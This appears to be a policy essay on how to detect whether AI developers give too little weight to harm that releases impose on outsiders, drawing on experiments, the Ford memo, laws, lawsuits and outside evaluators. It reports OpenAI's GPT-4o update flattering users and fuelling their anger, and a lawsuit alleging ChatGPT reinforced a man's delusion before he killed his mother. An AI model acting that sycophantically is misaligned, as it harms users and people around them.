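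The stranger in the shock experiment was anonymous, but the decider knew that one particular person would suffer. Before a release, a developer usually knows only that somebody may be hurt. In a 2007 experiment, people gave about twice as much to help one named child as to help millions of hungry people described with statistics. A later replication with about 1,000 participants found no such difference, so the lack of an identifiable victim is a weaker reason than it once seemed to doubt that the shock experiment's results apply to developers.

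The most serious harms from AI are large and unlikely, and may come years later, whereas a shock is small, certain and immediate. People often don't adjust their concern to the size of a harm. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

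The same habit could produce a high w when one stranger is at risk and a very low w when many are. Suppose an executive would pay $100 to avoid an injury and $200 to spare a stranger the same injury, which gives a w of 2. If he would pay only $2,000 to spare 1,000 strangers, he values each stranger's injury at $2, and his w is 0.02. He might show a high w in the shock experiment and still approve a release that he would reject if he gave each stranger's injury the same weight as his own.

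## Records and outside checks that could reveal a discount

The laboratory experiments could measure w, the weight people give to others' harm, because the experimenters knew how each choice would affect the decider and the stranger. For an AI release, the best substitute is the developer's own records. A test needs the developer's estimate of the harm and benefit to others, dated before the decision, because people tend to adjust later estimates to fit what happened. It also needs a comparable decision in which the harm would have fallen on the company, to show what the company does to avoid its own losses.

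In a famous 1973 memo to American safety regulators, Ford estimated the cost of preventing fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. Changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost about $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. Ford valued those losses at $49.5 million, using the regulators' own figure of $200,000 per death. On these figures, even a company that gave others' harm 2.5 times the weight of its own would have refused to make the change, although many people have cited the memo as proof that Ford put profit before lives. The real dispute is about the $200,000, which critics can challenge only because Ford wrote it down. The change would have been worthwhile at anything above about $690,000 per death.

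AI developers have published nothing so explicit about a release.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI came fairly close in May 2025 with a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. On 25 April it had updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It chose the favourable user data over the testers' unease and launched. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, and admitted in the post that launching had been the wrong decision. The New York Times, which interviewed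 more than 40 current and former employees, later reported that people who tried this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

The update mainly endangered users, but a chatbot that fuels someone's anger can also endanger the people around them. Those people could not have influenced the data, because the A/B test measured what users liked and OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

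OpenAI therefore had numbers for the benefit but only an impression of the harm. In this situation, a company can easily neglect outsiders without anyone deciding to. But w can't be inferred from the post, which doesn't estimate the harm, and the testers may have been worried only about an irritating tone. OpenAI also wrote the post afterward, when it had reason to describe the mistake as an honest one.

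### Lawsuits over people who never used the product

Courts can force a company to hand over documents it might not otherwise publish. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself that August after long conversations with ChatGPT. The estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing of the original GPT-4o to one week in May 2024, over its safety team's objections, to launch a day before Google announced new products.

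A court would still have to establish these claims, but the one about testing has some independent support. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had felt pressure to finish the tests in a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners. The tests concerned catastrophic risks, so they may have had nothing to do with delusions. If the safety team put its objections in writing, the documents would show what it feared and whether that included harm to people like Adams.

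In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed a Canadian user's violent messages months earlier, and that some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police because it judged that the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk. The user later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and families of victims have sued. A high threshold is defensible because reporting every violent message would expose many harmless users to the police. But if OpenAI calls the police more readily when a user threatens its own staff than when a user threatens outsiders, on equally strong evidence, that would suggest a discount.

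A court file can show how a company made one bad decision, but it is a poor guide to how the company usually decides, because lawyers quote the most damaging documents and nobody sues over a launch that a company quietly delayed. Lawsuits also come years after the decision.

### What employees have said

Employees may know what their managers privately expect. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. If they are right, those executives expect more harm than they admit in public.

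In November, more employees spoke anonymously to Axios for a report with over two dozen sources. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays two of their complaints, that executives might choose profit over safety and that executives had become "out of touch" with how severe the risks are. An executive who knowingly chooses profit gives the harm little weight, while one who is out of touch underestimates it. The second complaint is hard to reconcile with Coxon's account of private fear, unless the employees had different executives in mind.

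International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report does not name the employees or include a response from executives to the claim about profit. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

*The Blaze*, a conservative outlet that opposes slowing AI down, asks a fair question about Coxon in *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026): which decisions endangered people, and what is the evidence? The public statements from September and November don't identify a release that managers approved despite a written estimate of serious harm. They are better evidence of how worried the staff are than of how executives weigh risks to outsiders. Representative Greg Casar wants the public to hear from the employees directly.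 At a hearing, members of Congress could ask them for dates, estimates and the names of the decision-makers.

### What the law makes developers record

A law can require a developer to record its assessment at the time, before any death or resignation. The US federal government required no transparency from AI developers as of April 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), so states have legislated first. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

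| | What the developer records | Who sees it, and when | Does it estimate harm to the public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | A summary of its catastrophic risk assessment for each new frontier model | The public, by the time of release | For catastrophes only, with no number required |
| California, SB 53 | A summary of the risks from using models inside the company | The state's emergency office, normally every three months | As above |
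| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports | The public, and a state office within 72 hours of an incident | Much the same as California |
| EU code of practice | A report on the model's risks, why they are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed | The EU's AI Office, usually by the time of release; the public may get a summary | Yes, for four kinds of large-scale risk, in numbers or words |

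Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits to this kind of regime. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules, but those rules may give little weight to risks to outsiders.

California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far lower than OpenAI's for severe harm, but it would still exclude the death of Suzanne Adams, the undressing of women on X and the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer can also remove trade secrets from what it publishes. It must keep the full version for five years, which is long enough for an investigator to compare the estimate with what happened.

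The EU's report is the most useful of these records because it has to explain how the company decided to go ahead. But outsiders can't read it. None of these rules requires the developer to record what it expected to gain or what a delay would have cost. Without those figures, a regulator can judge whether an estimate of harm was reasonable but can't work out w.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies document risk trade-offs and the reasons for them, which would fill part of this gap. It draws on research about Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records also help a company in court by showing that it took care. This is probably true for a careful company, but a company that neglects outsiders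 has good reason not to record this.

Records can be missing for innocent reasons too, so a missing record is evidence only if a rule required it. The system card for v3.2, a model the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in late 2025, did not mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the company may have run tests without publishing them.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests reporting near misses as well as actual harm. This would help in estimating w, because near misses are much more common than disasters, and after each one the developer decides whether to stop. Governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute would see the risk reports, and the people at risk would depend on them to act.

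Companies' voluntary disclosures are already somewhat suggestive of a discount. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies with the ratings from their Delphi study. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their sector vulnerable to it, but not if experts considered them responsible for dealing with it. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

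This pattern could come from companies caring mainly about themselves, or from the rules for annual reports, which are meant to inform shareholders of dangers to the company. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed at the time. Saeri and colleagues cite one reason to expect compulsory disclosure to change behaviour as well as reveal it. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers.

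### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei conceded the basic weakness of self-reporting in his September essay, quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, he wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with nearly the same access as an employee, can look at what the company left out.

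In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they hide. Evaluators at the lowest of three access levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

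METR's earlier review of Anthropic's claims about automated research shows that an outsider with internal data can challenge a developer's assessment of a risk. To find out how much weight executives give that risk, METR would also need to see how much money the company expected to lose by delaying a release.

An outside reviewer might not get to see the most revealing documents. Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information are off limits. Companies have good reasons to protect legal advice, but lawyers often assess what harm to a stranger would cost. At Cruise, the deputy general counsel was the one who regarded a robotaxi's dragging of a pedestrian as the biggest issue. A company that wanted to hide such a discussion could also invite a lawyer to the meeting and claim privilege, although courts don't always accept this.

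Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The team's size matters less for a study of launch decisions, since six people could review a few dozen of those.

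The other objection is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Before the October agreement, according to CNA, both companies also sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, alleges that Anthropic's investors, its founders and a movement close to them control the field. The piece overstates this, but people in AI safety do often share funders and friends. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has itself proposed a framework for a federal law under which evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignment would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

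### Amodei's proposals for a law

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises them:

1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models.
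3. Evaluators with employee-like access work inside every frontier developer.
4. A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before the developer can use it to improve future models.
5. The government can block the training or use of a model whose abilities have passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The first principle would do the most to reveal a discount, because it would create a dated assessment before anyone knows how the model turns out. The waiting period would also give evaluators time to read that assessment. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which is probably too short to do much more than check that the paperwork exists. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply, so victims could still demand documents in court.

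thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts that a law can stop a company from gaming its risk assessments. He says that Anthropic already wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps a separate policy for its actual decisions. If that became normal, an investigator who relied on the official record would be studying the wrong document.

Testing achieves less if the tester can't stop a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this criticism of another plan, for the US government's AI testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. Amodei's plan does include a power to block. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in September, was more cautious. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft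 Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model.

Some opponents think the rules would protect the companies already in the lead, which can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a start-up can. That is a real drawback, though it would be small if the rules applied only to the few developers that train frontier models. Casar, by contrast, argues in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that slowing down isn't enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If he is right, better records are irrelevant for the most dangerous systems, since no estimate would justify building them.

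Congress may soon consider some of these measures. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook for AI legislation to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### Comparing delays

With the right records, an evaluator could run a fairly simple test. Suppose a company finds a problem just before each of two similar launches, and its staff put the expected loss at $20 million in both cases. The first is a billing fault, and the company would bear the whole loss. The second helps fraudsters rob people who don't use the product, and the company expects to pay nothing. Each day of repairs removes a fifth of the remaining expected loss, and each day of delay costs the company $1 million in profit.

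The first day of repairs saves $4 million, the second $3.2 million, the seventh $1.05 million and the eighth $840,000. The company should therefore delay the first launch by seven days, and the second launch by the same amount if it gives outsiders equal weight. The table shows what other delays would imply.

| Delay to protect outsiders | Weight on their harm (w) that fits |
| --- | --- |
| None | Below 0.25 |
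| 2 days | 0.31 to 0.39 |
| 4 days | 0.49 to 0.61 |
| 7 days | 0.95 to 1.19 |
| 10 days | 1.86 to 2.33 |

One pair is weak evidence, because an engineer may have been ill or a repair may have gone unexpectedly well. The evaluator would need to match many pairs of problems by expected loss, probability, speed of repair and cost of delay. If the company waited an average of three days less when the problem affected outsiders, and that gap typically varied by about five days from pair to pair, the evaluator would need roughly two dozen pairs for a good chance of detecting the difference. No developer has that many major releases, but ordinary product updates could supply enough pairs. Consistently shorter delays for outsiders across such a sample would count as a discount.

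The result could still mislead in either direction. Harm to outsiders usually hurts the company too, through bad publicity or lost customers. Suppose the fraud would also cost the company $8 million, and the repairs would reduce that loss at the same rate. A four-day delay then implies a w of only about 0.09 to 0.21, because self-interest explains most of the wait. An evaluator who ignored the company's own loss would overestimate how much it cared about outsiders.

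A reader could also infer a discount where there is none. If the company believes that fraudsters would otherwise use a rival's model, it might reasonably delay for only a day or two even if it gave outsiders equal weight. The record should therefore give both the absolute and the marginal risk, and do the same for benefits.

Biased estimates are harder to deal with. If staff who want to launch estimate a fraud risk at $20 million, but would have said $60 million had the company been the victim, the paired delays will look equal and the test will miss the discount. It will also miss problems that nobody looked for, as apparently happened at X with the risks of Grok's image editor. An evaluator should compare how much the company spends looking for each kind of problem, as well as how long it waits after finding one.

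Companies would also learn that someone was comparing their delays. They might respond by treating outsiders better, or merely by writing more convenient estimates.

### Forecasts, fixed rules and panels

Scoring forecasts is one way to catch estimates that conveniently understate harm to outsiders. Before each launch, staff would state the probability of specific events, such as a fraud that costs strangers more than $1 million or a fault that costs the company the same amount. Suppose they forecast 50 events of each kind and give every event a 10% probability. About five of each kind should happen. If five of the company's losses occur but 12 of the outsiders' do, the staff are underestimating harm to outsiders in particular. If the events were independent and the forecasts were right, 12 or more would happen only about 0.3% of the time.

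People might underestimate harm to outsiders because they care less about it or because they get less information about it. In either case, a company that compared its forecasts with recorded losses would know to raise its estimates. The count of outsiders' losses would probably be too low, since many victims never find out that an AI system was involved, so the real bias could be worse than the comparison shows. The comparison is of little use for catastrophes, because checking a forecast of a one-in-1,000 chance would take thousands of launches.

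Before seeing the test results, a company can also decide what would stop a launch. If OpenAI had agreed in advance that serious unease among expert testers would delay an update, the popularity of the new GPT-4o could not have outweighed that unease so easily. OpenAI later adopted a similar policy, promising to let such concerns block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

Companies can change such rules. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. But that version lacked the detailed warning tests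 included in the original promise.

A change like this may be sensible, because rules written in 2023 were partly guesses about models that did not exist yet. It would be more suspicious if a company often relaxed its rules just as they were about to delay a product, and relaxed those protecting outsiders more readily than those protecting its own secrets. Dated versions of the rules, with reasons for each change, would let an evaluator check for this pattern.

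Even with forecasts and rules, the company still decides how bad each harm is. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, academics and civil society should help set the limits on risk, because the risks fall on everyone. Developers could also ask the people a particular release is most likely to affect. Before X added its editing button, a panel of women and parents who post family photos would probably have quickly asked for an opt-out.

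In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for how a chatbot should behave, but it didn't ask them whether to release the model. To consult a panel about a release, the company would have to show the panel its estimates, explain who would benefit, and answer the panel's objections in writing. A panel of hospital and school staff couldn't judge how likely Astra was to help an attacker, and its views might depend heavily on who briefed it. But its members could say how many days without their records system they would accept in exchange for a quicker repair of the system's security holes. If the developer had assumed they would accept far more days than they said, its estimate of the harm was too low.
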